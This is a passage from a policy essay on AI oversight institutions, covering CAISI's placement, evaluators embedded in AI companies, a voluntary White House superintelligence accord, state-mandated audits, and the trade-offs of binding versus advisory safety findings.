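Moving the centre to another department is further off. The smaller bill would allow, but not require, the commerce secretary to study a move within the department. The Energy Department, one of the possible hosts, has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and experience of national security work. A move there would give CAISI more expert colleagues, but the new host could overrule it just as easily.

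### Evaluators inside companies and outside auditors

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than those who receive a finished model. METR's stay at Anthropic let it study the speed of the company's research, which no test of a released model could have shown. OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal systems. These arrangements should let evaluators learn of problems earlier, perhaps while staff are still discussing them.

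A company that hosts embedded evaluators decides how long they stay and what they can publish, and they may also rely on it for computing power. An agreement would be stronger if it set the evaluators' term in advance, let them take concerns directly to the board, and required the company to mark and explain each redaction. Without such terms, embedding evaluators improves the measurement of AI capabilities more than it improves decision-makers' response to the findings.

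Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, the accord calls for risk assessments, internal checks on what models can do, and outside reviews, with cyberattacks among its main concerns. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force.

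It is also unclear who would notice if a company broke its promise. Trump linked the new Super Intelligence Force to the accord, but nothing the administration had released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing it. Trump has also ruled out federal AI regulation. The Force's leader, Jay Clayton, has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry. One important difference is that a bank that ignores its supervisors can face penalties.

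Still, a public promise can have some effect, because a company that signed the accord and then refused an outside review would have to explain itself to journalists, customers and perhaps a court. The accord will be easier to judge once the first reviews are complete. It will have created something close to a duty to respond if a company changes a product after an auditor criticises it, and if outsiders can read both the criticism and the company's reply.

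Illinois has turned to audits required by state law, which a company cannot drop as easily as a voluntary pledge. But if a law requires only an audit, the company can ignore an alarming report. The law would do more if it also required the company's directors to respond to each finding by a set date and send their responses to a regulator. The auditor's independence matters too, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

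### The price of binding advice

If replies are so easy to give, legislators might prefer to make the advice binding, but that would change what the unit reports. Suppose its staff put the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. As advisers, they can report that figure and let the chief executive or minister weigh it against the benefits of release. If their verdict automatically stops the release, they have to say whether the model is dangerous, yes or no. Staff who fear being blamed for a needless delay may say no and leave the 20% risk unrecorded, while those who fear being blamed for a disaster may block too many releases.

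Binding power would also give companies and politicians more reason to fight over who led the unit, and a new government more reason to replace its staff. Even advisers without a veto become political targets if their advice constrains ministers. In October 2025 the leader of Britain's Conservative Party, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which would remove the Climate Change Committee's legal basis. A unit that only publishes findings and receives answers is less of a target, but Gabbard's closure of the Strategic Futures Group shows that it can still be shut down.

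The third risk is losing access, which CAISI and UK AISI have only with companies' consent. If a bad result could block a product, more companies might delay or withdraw from testing. To prevent this, the House bill would bar federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer on the basis of information it shares with the centre. American law similarly protects accident investigations by barring the use of the NTSB's official reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

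Under the bill's protection, if CAISI learned from a company's documents that a model was dangerous, a regulator might have to find the same fact elsewhere before acting on it. Legislators could exempt imminent risks to life from this protection. They could also make access compulsory, as the EU has done. A company could then no longer refuse the test, though it could still be slow and unhelpful.

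A duty to answer avoids most of these drawbacks because the decision stays with the minister or chief executive. The company loses little by cooperating, and the unit can report its doubts as probabilities. The main drawback is the time it takes officials, which grows with the number of recommendations. If a unit demanded a formal reply to every finding, the replies would soon become careless, so the duty would work best if it covered only the few warnings the unit considered most serious.
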